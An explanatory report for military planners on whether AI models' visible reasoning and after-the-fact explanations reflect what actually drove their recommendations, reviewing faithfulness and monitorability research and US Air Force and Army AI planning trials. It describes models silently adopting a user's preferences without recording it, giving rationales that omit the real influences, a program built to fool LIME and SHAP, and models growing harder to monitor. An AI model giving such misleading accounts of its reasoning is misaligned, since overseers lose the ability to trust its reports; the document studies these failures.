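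The percentages will not carry over to current systems, because all three models that Jia and Mu tested are small and, by late 2026, old. The model with special training in reasoning followed fewer planted errors, and difficulty affected it less.

These methods can show whether the chain affects the answer, but they cannot show why the model wrote that chain. For example, the commander's email might lead a model to consider only southern sites. If the model then compared those sites carefully and every line affected the result, the chain would pass an inserted-error test even if it did not mention the email, which influenced the answer most.

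### Which steps matter

Even if some steps matter, a reader still has to identify them. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of individual steps. They stopped a model just before a step, let it finish 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same from just after the step and took the difference between the two rates as the step's importance.

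In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark made no difference, but the second led it to a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised the chance of reaching its final answer from about 52 to about 94 per cent. A reader could not have told from the wording which remark mattered.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. A model trained specifically for the task did much better on reasoning chains that ended in a wrong answer than on chains that ended in a right one. The study did not test human readers, so it does not establish how well officers would do. The reasoning models it examined were small, and most of the problems were mathematical.

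A low importance score shows that the answer did not depend on that particular sentence. Even a step that contains good reasoning scores zero if the model would have reached the same answer by another route. For example, "The river is too deep in the north" may score zero because the model would have found the depth a few lines later anyway.

As in Jia and Mu's results, the difficulty of the problem mattered. Reasoning chains for hard competition problems almost always contained at least one step that clearly shifted the answer, while chains for easier problems contained such a step less often.

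A planner may check the lines that sound decisive and miss the ones that determined the recommendation. For example, the model's reasoning may include the line "surprise is the key to this operation" when the recommendation depended on a figure for hours of darkness three paragraphs earlier, which an officer debating surprise might only skim.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also compare a chain with the model's internal activity, for example by using a probe, a small statistical program that learns to predict something from that activity. Boppana and colleagues, whose 2026 work Young cites, used probes to show that a model's answer is sometimes settled early, while the rest of the chain still reads as if the question were open. If a probe can predict "ford" after the second line of a long chain, the later comparison of ford and bridge probably did not determine the answer.

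Probes, which read information from a model's internal activity, are easy to overrate. Jia and Mu trained one to predict whether a model would ignore, correct or follow a planted error, and it was at first right 99.9 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 75 per cent after they replaced their faulty labels with better ones. When they then shifted the model's internal activity in the directions the probe had identified, its behaviour mostly stayed the same, so the probe had found a sign of the behaviour but not a reliable way to control it.

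Anthropic's researchers have traced the internal steps behind individual answers in more detail. This can distinguish real calculation from rationalisation, but Jia and Mu note that it is very laborious and covers only single examples. Most headquarters would also be unable to do it, because a user of a commercial chatbot normally sees only its text, not its internal activity.

### When the model needs to write things down

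METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, made the optimistic case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), starting from the observation that most hints are trivial to use. A model needs no working to copy an answer that a professor has supplied, so it has little to write about the hint. METR accepts that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but asks whether the chain contains enough for a developer to monitor a model in practice. In its longer account, METR says the chain is better understood as a scratchpad than as a narrative, and that a scratchpad can be revealing without being a full record.

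METR gave models questions they could not answer without a clue, along with the clues. Some clues were too complicated for a model to use without writing out its reasoning. In those cases, according to the *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), the visible reasoning almost always contained enough for an automatic monitor to tell that the model was using a clue.

Dhoot's replication, *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, supports this with tests of 11 models from six families. The models followed simple hints without acknowledging them at well above the baseline rate, but stayed close to that rate when the hint required computation. Together with Jia and Mu's results, this makes a good case that a chain of thought is most worth reading when the model could not have done the task without it.

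Much of a course of action requires a model to keep track of many quantities, as when it schedules 90 tanks, six bridging vehicles and an artillery move on one road. Its visible reasoning is likely to show where those quantities came from, so an officer checking the timetable should read that reasoning.

The commander's preference, by contrast, works like a simple hint, because the model can follow "the boss likes the south" without calculating anything. The same chain of reasoning could therefore be a reliable guide to the march timings but a poor guide to why the model chose the southern route.

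The optimistic case may also be weakening. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) both indicate that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. METR's argument still holds for tasks a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning, but there are fewer and fewer of these. A model that has to write out its working to produce a timetable this year may be able to do without it next year.

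### The commander's preference as a hint

A headquarters is full of unintentional hints. For example, the commander might mention liking the southern route, the chief of staff might be known to distrust the bridge, or every document since last year's estimate might have repeated its assumption that the enemy would not counterattack at night. Once a model has access to the staff's files, any of these hints can enter the prompt without the planner noticing.

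*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this situation. Its 5,100-item test gave 15 open-weight models questions about matters of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of what the user preferred. The evidence appeared either in the user's own message or in material that a software tool had apparently retrieved. It was either a plain summary of the preference or raw emails, notes or messages from which the model had to infer it.

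A reasoning chain counted only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference; mentioning the preference was not enough. On all 15 models, chains met that standard less often when the preference came from retrieved material than when the user supplied it, and less often when the model had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it. The gap between retrieved and user-supplied preferences ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

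To see how often a preference slips through, the researchers multiplied two rates:

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × share of those whose chain records no decision to do so.

If half the answers follow the preference and 60 per cent of those record the decision, the silent adoption rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent of all answers. On every model, the rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for retrieved material than for the user's message.

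Some of those answers may have matched the preference by coincidence. The test used both sides of each question, so a model that always leaned the same way would match about half the time whatever the emails contained. The researchers limited this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm side without the cue. Coincidence also could not easily explain why the same text affected the chain differently depending on where it appeared.

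When the researchers told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer, the gap between the two routes narrowed on seven models and widened on four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models silently adopted preferences in the user's message more often, which is no improvement. A warning that a monitoring system would review the reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

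A commander's email in a searchable archive is the bad case, because the model retrieves the email and has to infer the preference from it. Formal planning guidance that a planner pastes into the prompt is the better case. Doctrine also calls for that guidance to shape the plan, so the model's visible reasoning should cite it. The problem is a casual preference that the model treats as a criterion even though the commander never set it as one.

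In the decision briefing, the commander could think the model's output independently supports that preference when it only reflects it. If the email's influence had appeared in the chain of thought, the operations officer could have told the commander or had the options drawn up again without the email.

If the model assumes, without stating it, that the enemy will not counterattack at night, all three of its crossings may depend on that assumption. The staff may then brief them without listing the assumption or preparing a branch plan.

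How reassuring is it when a chain does not mention the email? Suppose that emails of this kind sway half of a model's recommendations, and that the chain acknowledges the influence in 70 per cent of those cases and never otherwise. If the chain is silent, the chance that the email swayed the recommendation is

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 0.23, or 23 per cent.

If the chain acknowledges the influence only 35 per cent of the time, roughly the rate Young found when the hint was an earlier answer, there is still a 39 per cent chance that the influence was present when the chain doesn't mention it. The starting figure of one half is invented, and a staff would need its own. But the absence of any mention only reduces the risk, and reduces it least for influences that models seldom acknowledge.

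### Plans have no answer key

Most of these experiments depend on questions with one right answer. Young's hints always pointed to a wrong option, so a switch to that option was suspicious in itself. A switch to the southern ford is harder to judge, because the ford may be the better choice and the commander may have good reasons for liking it. Without an answer key, a tester has to compare how often the model recommends the ford with and without the email. A staff can run this check itself.

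Gema and colleagues show that researchers can study questions without a right answer, but a vote on a local controversy is far simpler than a COA. A plan contains dozens of linked choices, and a preference might slightly affect the choice of site, the weight given to surprise and the estimate of enemy strength without flipping any single answer. None of the experiments described here used military plans or planners, so they suggest what kind of omission to expect but can't be used to estimate how often it would occur in a brigade.

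A headquarters also cannot look up a reliable figure for how faithfully its model's visible reasoning reflects what produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure and report them differently, and Google DeepMind does not systematically include them in its safety framework reports.

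Several commercial chatbots show users a summary of the reasoning and hide the full version, so the planner may not be reading the same kind of text that researchers test. A summary can leave out the one line that mentions the commander's email, and the planner would have no way to know. Before relying on the visible reasoning or filing it in the record of a decision, a staff should find out from the supplier whether it is the full version or a summary.

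## Are the reasons a model gives afterwards the real ones?

The reasons on a briefing slide are usually a post-hoc rationale, written to support an option that already exists. A rationale written by a language model often contains real information about what drives the model's answers, slightly more than an outsider's explanation would. But it also omits some strong influences, and in a minority of cases it misleads the reader about what the model would do next.

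### A new text

Unlike a chain of thought, a rationale written afterwards cannot have helped to produce the answer. When the operations officer asks why the model chose the ford, the software gives the model the conversation so far, ending with her question, and the model predicts the text that should come next. It has no log of its earlier computation. Some trace of what led to the ford may still be available, because the model processes the earlier text again or reuses stored results, but the explanation need not draw on it. The model would use the same process to write a case for the bridge if the officer asked for one.

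Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports on the internal activity of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model as it added 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but developed its own way of adding during training.

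The schoolbook explanation soundly proves that the answer is 95, even though it misdescribes how the model got there. Tracing the model's computation is too laborious to establish whether the reasons it gives for a COA are the real ones, and in 2025 tracing captured only part of the computation even for short prompts.

### The counterfactual test

Researchers therefore mostly test explanations without looking inside the model, by changing its input. Suppose an explanation includes a claim about a factor such as the bridge's load limit.

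- p is the full prompt, including the mission, the survey and the email.
- p′ is the same prompt with X changed and everything else left alone.
- A(p) is the model's answer to the original prompt, and A(p′) is its answer to the changed one.

Changing a factor in the prompt should change the model's answer if its explanation calls that factor decisive, and should leave the answer the same if the explanation calls it irrelevant.

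A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is therefore not definitive evidence about an explanation. It is safer to run each prompt many times. Let R(p) be the share of runs that recommend the ford. Then

effect of X = R(p) − R(p′).

Suppose the model recommends the ford in 90 of 100 runs and gives the bridge's weakness as its reason. The staff changes the survey so that the bridge can carry any tank, and the model still recommends the ford in 88 runs, so the load limit had an effect of only two percentage points. The staff then restores the survey and removes the commander's email, and the figure falls to 40. The email, which the explanation did not mention, had an effect of 50 points.

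The test can mislead if two factors are each enough to produce the answer. If either the email or the weak bridge alone would lead the model to choose the ford, changing just one makes no difference, so the tester has to change both. An edit can also change more than the tester intended. If the email also reports mines on the northern road, deleting the email removes a good reason to choose the ford.

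An explanation can also pass the test without describing how the model reached its answer. Changing 36 to 37 changes the sum exactly as it would in schoolbook addition, even though the model adds in a different way. This matters less to a commander, who mainly wants to know which facts and preferences the recommendation depends on.

An explanation also should not score well just for mentioning everything. A slide that lists every fact in the prompt omits no influence, but it doesn't show the commander which facts mattered. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) therefore measures whether explanations mention influential changes more often than those with little effect. In one of its examples, inserting the word "grayish" had a large effect on a model's answer, but the explanation gave no sign of it.

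### Stated and actual influence

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to whole concepts, such as a job candidate's age or a patient's symptoms. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compared a man and a woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, so that the woman now had the man's original qualifications, the model still preferred the woman 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

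In the main experiment, a second language model listed the concepts in each question and rewrote the question with one of them removed or changed. The researchers collected 50 responses to each version. They measured a concept's actual influence by how much the distribution of answers changed, and its stated influence by how often the explanations implied that it mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between actual and stated influence. A score of 1 means stated influence rises exactly in line with actual influence, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

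| Model | Questions designed to reveal social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

These scores are rough because there were only 30 questions of each kind. Claude's medical score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.59. The models are also old by late 2026, so the kinds of omission are more useful than the scores.

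One medical question was about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food and treatment. Her mental state on arrival influenced Claude's answers most, but its explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much less influence. A doctor would accept those as good reasons, so nothing in the explanations would lead them to question the reasoning.

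The study also found explanations that hid the effect of safety training. One question described a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. The models almost always declined to choose, and the GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help, although the question was no clearer. Safety training could similarly push a planning model towards a cautious COA that it then justifies on tactical grounds, though the study did not test plans.

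Those experiments used questions that researchers had chosen in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and had an AI agent investigate each case with 5 to 15 edits. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce in 26 of 30 responses. Few people reading the original answer would have suspected that the names of two quantities in the code mattered, but when the agent changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which left the arithmetic unchanged, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

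The researchers also gave a strong model three tools for reading Gemma's internal activity, but none improved its predictions of which edits would matter. Editing the prompt measures the effect directly, and a complete investigation cost only about one or two dollars.

### Predicting the next answer

An explanation might miss some influences and still be useful. If the model's explanation for choosing the ford is that the river will be low, the staff should be able to predict what the model would recommend after heavy rain. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measure in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and obtained the best results so far for self-explanations.

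They asked 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign. Five models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers and predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in one or two details. The observers did this with and without the explanation, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The score is

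gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an observer is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent, which is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removed.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11 to 37 per cent. To check whether a model had any advantage in explaining itself, the researchers replaced its explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in all five families they compared, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The other models' explanations produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit came from having a competent explanation of the answer, whichever model wrote it.

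About 6 to 9 per cent of explanations from the commercial models listed in the study were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

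Of the seven subjects, moral dilemmas had the lowest gain, at 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for diagnosing diabetes. If planning follows the same pattern, a model's explanation will be a better guide to how it judges feasibility than to how it weighs expected casualties, which is part of the acceptability test.

These results are in some ways too favorable to apply directly to a briefing slide. The cases were short lists of features with two possible answers, far simpler than a COA. The researchers also varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so the figures do not describe post-hoc rationales alone. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models acting as observers can make the prediction without using the explanation.

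A commander might instead ask what news would change the recommendation. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested whether models can answer that kind of question. Ten open-weight models judged film reviews and pairs of sentences, then made the smallest edits they could that were meant to change their own judgement. The researchers fed the edited text back to see whether the judgement changed. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. That trend has to level off at some point, and Mayne and colleagues found no clear effect of size among commercial models.

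When the researchers told a model to identify its main reason before editing the text, its edits fell more often on words that people had marked as important but changed the model's judgement less often. An officer who asks for "the key factor" may therefore get an answer that looks more like good staff work but less accurately describes how the model reached its judgement.

### Can a model observe its own workings?

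If a model could observe its own computation, which researchers call privileged access, its explanations would deserve more trust than an outsider's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

The evidence is divided. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than another model trained on records of that behaviour. But when other researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Models are also no better at estimating their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their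 output is, than at estimating another model's.

Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tried a more direct method. He added a pattern representing a concept, such as writing in capitals, to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. VentureBeat reported that Claude detected the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions and often made up details. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, later found moderate detection rates with no false alarms.

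Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition that those experiments lacked. They wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept, without altering its internal activity. Models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported this as an injected thought. Even when the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a possible answer, the models could not reliably distinguish it from an injected thought. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. The paper concludes that nobody has yet shown that models can introspect, which leaves open whether they can.

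A staff mostly wants to know whether text in the prompt, such as the email, influenced the recommendation. If models cannot reliably distinguish a loaded prompt from tampering with their internal activity, a model's statement that it disregarded the email is weak evidence that it did.

The most encouraging study for planners tested whether models can report the weights behind their choices, like those in a decision matrix. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary people. One person chose between flats, another between refrigerators, and each weighed five attributes using random weights that never appeared in the training text. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

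The weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights their choices revealed. Versions without this training scored close to zero, so the trained models were not guessing from common sense. But a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation. A model that reports giving surprise twice the weight of losses may have the order right and the ratio badly wrong.

### Training explanations to match behaviour

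Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on examples of correct reports, and the correlation for other imaginary people rose to about 0.75. The correlation also rose for choices where nobody had instilled any weights, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model. The best figure for people in comparable studies is about 0.80. The researchers do not claim that the models were introspecting, since the training may only have taught them to describe themselves accurately.

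Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for this kind of agreement directly. Standard training scores each response separately, but they would score sets of related responses together, for example giving 0 when a model's description of itself fits its behaviour and −1 when it does not, and adjust the model to raise the average. A developer can change either the description or the behaviour to make the two match. If a model falsely claims to ignore the commander's casual remarks, the developer could train it to admit the influence, or to recommend the same crossing with and without the email.

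A model can be consistent and still give bad recommendations. One that always recommends fords, and whose explanations state this pattern, is consistent. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with the user.

Training often improves a model much more on the trained task than on other tasks. Karvonen and colleagues describe a method that gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on more general questions. In their own training, models that learned to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour also improved on kinds of prompt that the training had not included. But a different model trained on the same records predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so the training had apparently taught facts about how the first model behaves that another model could also learn.

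Training the same models to write open-ended explanations, which are closer to what a briefing needs, gave mixed results. The larger model's accuracy in recognising when a hint had determined its answer rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but the smaller model did not improve. In other cases, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

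### Systems that are not language models

Some military software ranks routes or recognises vehicles without a language model and gives no reasons in words. Developers often explain such systems with feature attribution, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records how the output changes and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in different orders, and credits each with the average change it makes to the output. Suppose a program gives a ford a score of 40, which rises to 50 if the night is dark, to 60 if the river is low, and to 90 if both are true. Darkness adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so SHAP credits it with 20. The low river adds 20 or 40, so it gets 30.

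Those credits add up to the full 50-point rise, but they don't show that 20 of the points appear only when both conditions hold. A planner who read them as independent benefits would overrate a dark night with a high river.

Researchers have found more serious failures in methods that explain a model's output afterwards. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave much the same picture after they replaced the model's learned settings with random ones. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a program that decided by race, but whose LIME and SHAP explanations pointed to harmless features. The program detected the artificial inputs that those methods use and based its decisions on the harmless features only for those inputs. In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and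 similar methods can be no better than random guessing at showing how changing an input would affect the output.

Attribution is still a quick way to find inputs worth testing. Researchers also apply it to language models, where it seems less informative than a written rationale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared attributions put into words with rationales the models wrote themselves, and according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, the rationales were substantially more useful for predicting behaviour. A simple ranking tool may need neither if it scores routes by a published formula for time, distance and fuel, because an officer can recalculate the score.

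The two kinds of system can also appear on one screen, with a chatbot explaining a ranking that separate software produced. Unless the chatbot receives the software's actual scores and weights, its explanation is a guess, even though the ranking and the explanation seem to the planner to come from the same system.

### Argument or testimony

A post-hoc rationale can serve in a briefing as an argument for the course of action or as testimony about how the model chose it. "The ford is the better site because the dam lowers the river on Wednesday nights" is an argument about the operation. Like the schoolbook addition, it can be sound even if the model reached its answer another way, and the staff can check it by calling the dam.

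"The model chose the ford because the river will be low" is a claim about the system, and it has some value as evidence because explanations of this kind improve predictions of what a model will do. But that improvement is an average over many cases, and the commander is making one decision. The explanation cannot rule out the email as the real reason for the choice. A staff that wants to make this claim in a briefing should support it with repeated runs in which the river level is changed.

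If the staff chose the ford and used the model only to write up the reasons, the model made no decision for the slide to explain. The slide is then purely an argument, and the officers should check that it gives the reasons on which they actually decided. If the model proposed the ford, a heading such as "Why the AI recommends the ford" could lead the commander to mistake an untested argument for an account of how the model reached its proposal. The staff could instead use the heading "Reasons for the ford" and name the officer who checked them, which limits the claim to what they can defend.

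## How have AI-generated courses of action done in military trials?

In US trials since 2025, software has drafted tactical options much faster than people, and in the best-known comparison more of its options would have worked. In other trials, it made errors that could have wrecked an operation. The organisers mostly measured speed, quantity and whether an option was workable. None seems to have published a score for the reasons behind an option.

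### 97 per cent against 48

The most widely quoted figures come from DASH 3 (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), an experiment the US Air Force ran in September 2025 at a battle laboratory's unclassified site in Las Vegas. The Air Force's own account is Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Six companies and one military team built software, which American, Canadian and British operators used.

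The task was to produce "battle COAs", sequences of actions for problems such as striking a distant target or moving aircraft to new bases. These are narrower than the COAs in a planning manual, which might involve getting a whole brigade across a river. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, said the software took less than a minute to produce options that accounted for risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. The best system's options were "viable and tactically valid" in 97 per cent of cases. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met that standard.

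Henley does not explain how anyone judged viability, how many options they judged, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. Richards and Arrington take viability to mean, in essence, that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces, which is close to doctrine's feasibility test. The number of options matters because a small sample can produce a high score by luck. If the best system produced 30 options and 29 passed, its score would round to 97 per cent, but a system with a true rate of 85 or 90 per cent could do that well by luck. Luck would hardly affect a score based on 3,000 options.

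The comparison is also between the best software and typical human crews. The Air Force did not publish scores for the other six teams' software or for the best human crew. The best software also worked from data that was better prepared than headquarters data usually is. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund explained that the company whose software achieved the 97 per cent had standardised the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written material into a form the software could use.

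The people were working outside their normal training. They had about 20 pages of briefing documents and an hour for the problems, and the organisers wanted them under stress. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They didn't have the classified networks and performance data they normally use, so they worked with unclassified approximations. Ohlund said people forgot or misremembered the briefing material under pressure, while the best software retained all of it. That is an advantage for software in a crisis. But 48 per cent is a poor estimate of what an experienced staff would achieve with two days to plan, and a staff following doctrine would also repair or reject the failures before briefing the commander.

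Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. This can be consistent with the 97 per cent figure, because an option may be workable in outline and still need an officer to finish it. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating COAs is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model of the process.

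His team saw no hallucinations, the invented or irrelevant output that language models sometimes produce. However, the simulation did not fully include weather, so organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. This gap matters because weather had caused a known error in the previous sprint.

### The earlier sprints

The first sprint, in April 2025, tested software for working out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against something on the battlefield, a step that comes before a COA. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that battle managers, the officers and enlisted specialists who direct aircraft during operations, first ran a scenario with their existing tools, then ran similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. Average decision time fell sevenfold and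 the software generated three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Because the unassisted run came first, practice may account for some of the improvement.

DASH 2, in July 2025, covered choosing the best available weapon system for a target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that organisers compared the speed, quantity and quality of people's work with and without the software. Accuracy was about the same in both cases. Roughly 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid. Officials estimated that one change to its algorithm would have raised the figure above 90, but the company had not yet made the change and rerun the test.

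Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people had produced three COAs in about 16 minutes, while AI tools had produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that as 400 times as many options per minute. Ohlund reported a sixteen-fold increase in speed for the same event. Claude and Ohlund were presumably timing different things, so a staff that sees either multiple quoted should check what it measures.

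Claude also said that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes were subtle, such as proposing infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Cloud can hide a target from an infrared sensor, so the option would fail even though the weapon, aircraft and target were all real. An officer who knows the weapon would catch this, but someone looking only for nonsense would probably miss it. Claude blamed the errors on the two-week development time and expected the error rate to fall, but still wanted people to check viability for the foreseeable future.

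The number of options makes that checking harder. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid. An officer would need nearly 17 hours to read all 6,000 at ten seconds each.

The software ranked its solutions, so users could concentrate on the top few. An overall validity rate does not show how often the top-ranked option was invalid. A tool whose solutions were 70 per cent valid overall could still rank a valid one first nearly every time, or it could repeat an error at the top of the list, such as ranking the infrared weapon first whenever it rained.

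DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the DASH 2 software often explained its rankings, and that the explanations gave battle managers more confidence in their decisions. The published results do not separate confidence in good recommendations from confidence in bad ones. If the reasons for using an infrared weapon under cloud were as reassuring as those for a sound choice, they made the error more dangerous.

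### Chaining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three functions in an experiment called MASH, with the Space Force taking part. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, another ranked the means of doing it, and a third built a COA by adding supporting capabilities. The tools came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

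Testing several tools in sequence is closer to real planning than testing one step, but it makes a recommendation harder to explain. If the first tool misidentifies a damaged merchant ship as hostile, the second might pick a suitable missile and the third might route an aircraft and a tanker to deliver it. An accurate explanation of the third tool's routing would not reveal the first tool's mistake to the commander.

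Operators were there partly to find such faults. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that they stress-tested the software's decision logic and that developers sitting behind them made changes. The organisers reported a marked rise in the volume and quality of COAs during the second week but did not say how they measured quality. Captain Adam Sochia said his team could complete five or six taskings in 50 minutes to an hour, the time one had taken a week earlier, though the team had also had a week's practice by then. The data analysis was still going on when DefenseScoop covered the experiment in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

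A later sprint gave vendors and operators live measurements of how each trial was going. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports a finding that software can free up operators' mental capacity, but gives no viability rate. Ohlund said the Air Force was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where people must weigh trade-offs. Such problems can have two viable options, and the commander has to choose between them, so a viability score will help less and the quality of the reasons will matter more.

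### A brigade at Fort Polk

The 101st Airborne brigade whose planners kept AI out of command decisions used it for most other staff work during its exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The three planners report in a Modern War Institute article that the brigade produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each. Army practice reserves two-thirds of the available time for subordinate units, so a brigade that plans for 23 hours needs about 69 hours between receiving the mission and starting the operation. The brigade also sent its battalions a warning order, an early notice that lets them start preparing, within an hour of receiving the division's order.

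The planners say this was faster than most brigades manage at a training centre, but they were describing their own unit and had no comparison group. They also give no score for the quality of the three plans, so the rotation is better evidence of how AI can fit into staff work than of how much it improves the result.

At Fort Polk, AI tools extracted tasks, limits and deadlines from the division's order and produced drafts for mission analysis. Once the order was in draft, the tools helped keep the timelines and synchronisation matrices up to date as the plan changed. The officers devised the COAs themselves because they thought this depended on imagination, knowledge of the ground and the commander's sense of acceptable risk. The work at Fort Polk therefore did not test machine-generated COAs, although people sometimes group it with trials that did.

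It does show what can go wrong with easier tasks. The section chiefs caught wrong unit names and inverted phase lines, the map lines units use to coordinate movement. They also found invented control measures, which are boundaries and other map markings that keep units coordinated. These had plausible names that did not appear in the original order. Some time and distance calculations were off by 30 to 60 minutes. If a brigade has eight hours of darkness for a river crossing that takes seven and a half, an error of that size could leave its last tanks still crossing at sunrise.

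The planners credit training and discipline for catching these mistakes. They do not say how many mistakes each order contained or how many the section chiefs missed. An officer could check for invented control measures by comparing the draft with the division's order. If a model had devised the whole COA, the officer would have no original to compare it with, only the maps, the running estimates and their own judgement.

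The trial conditions were also favorable, since the tools ran on unclassified networks with a steady connection that nobody was trying to cut. The planners advise other brigades to rehearse planning without AI, which would also test whether officers can still defend a plan when the software is unavailable.

### Two exercises at the Army War College

The clearest example of officers trusting a bad AI-generated plan comes from a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team with access to Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of what they had seen in earlier experiments, the organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the start. The team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed it.

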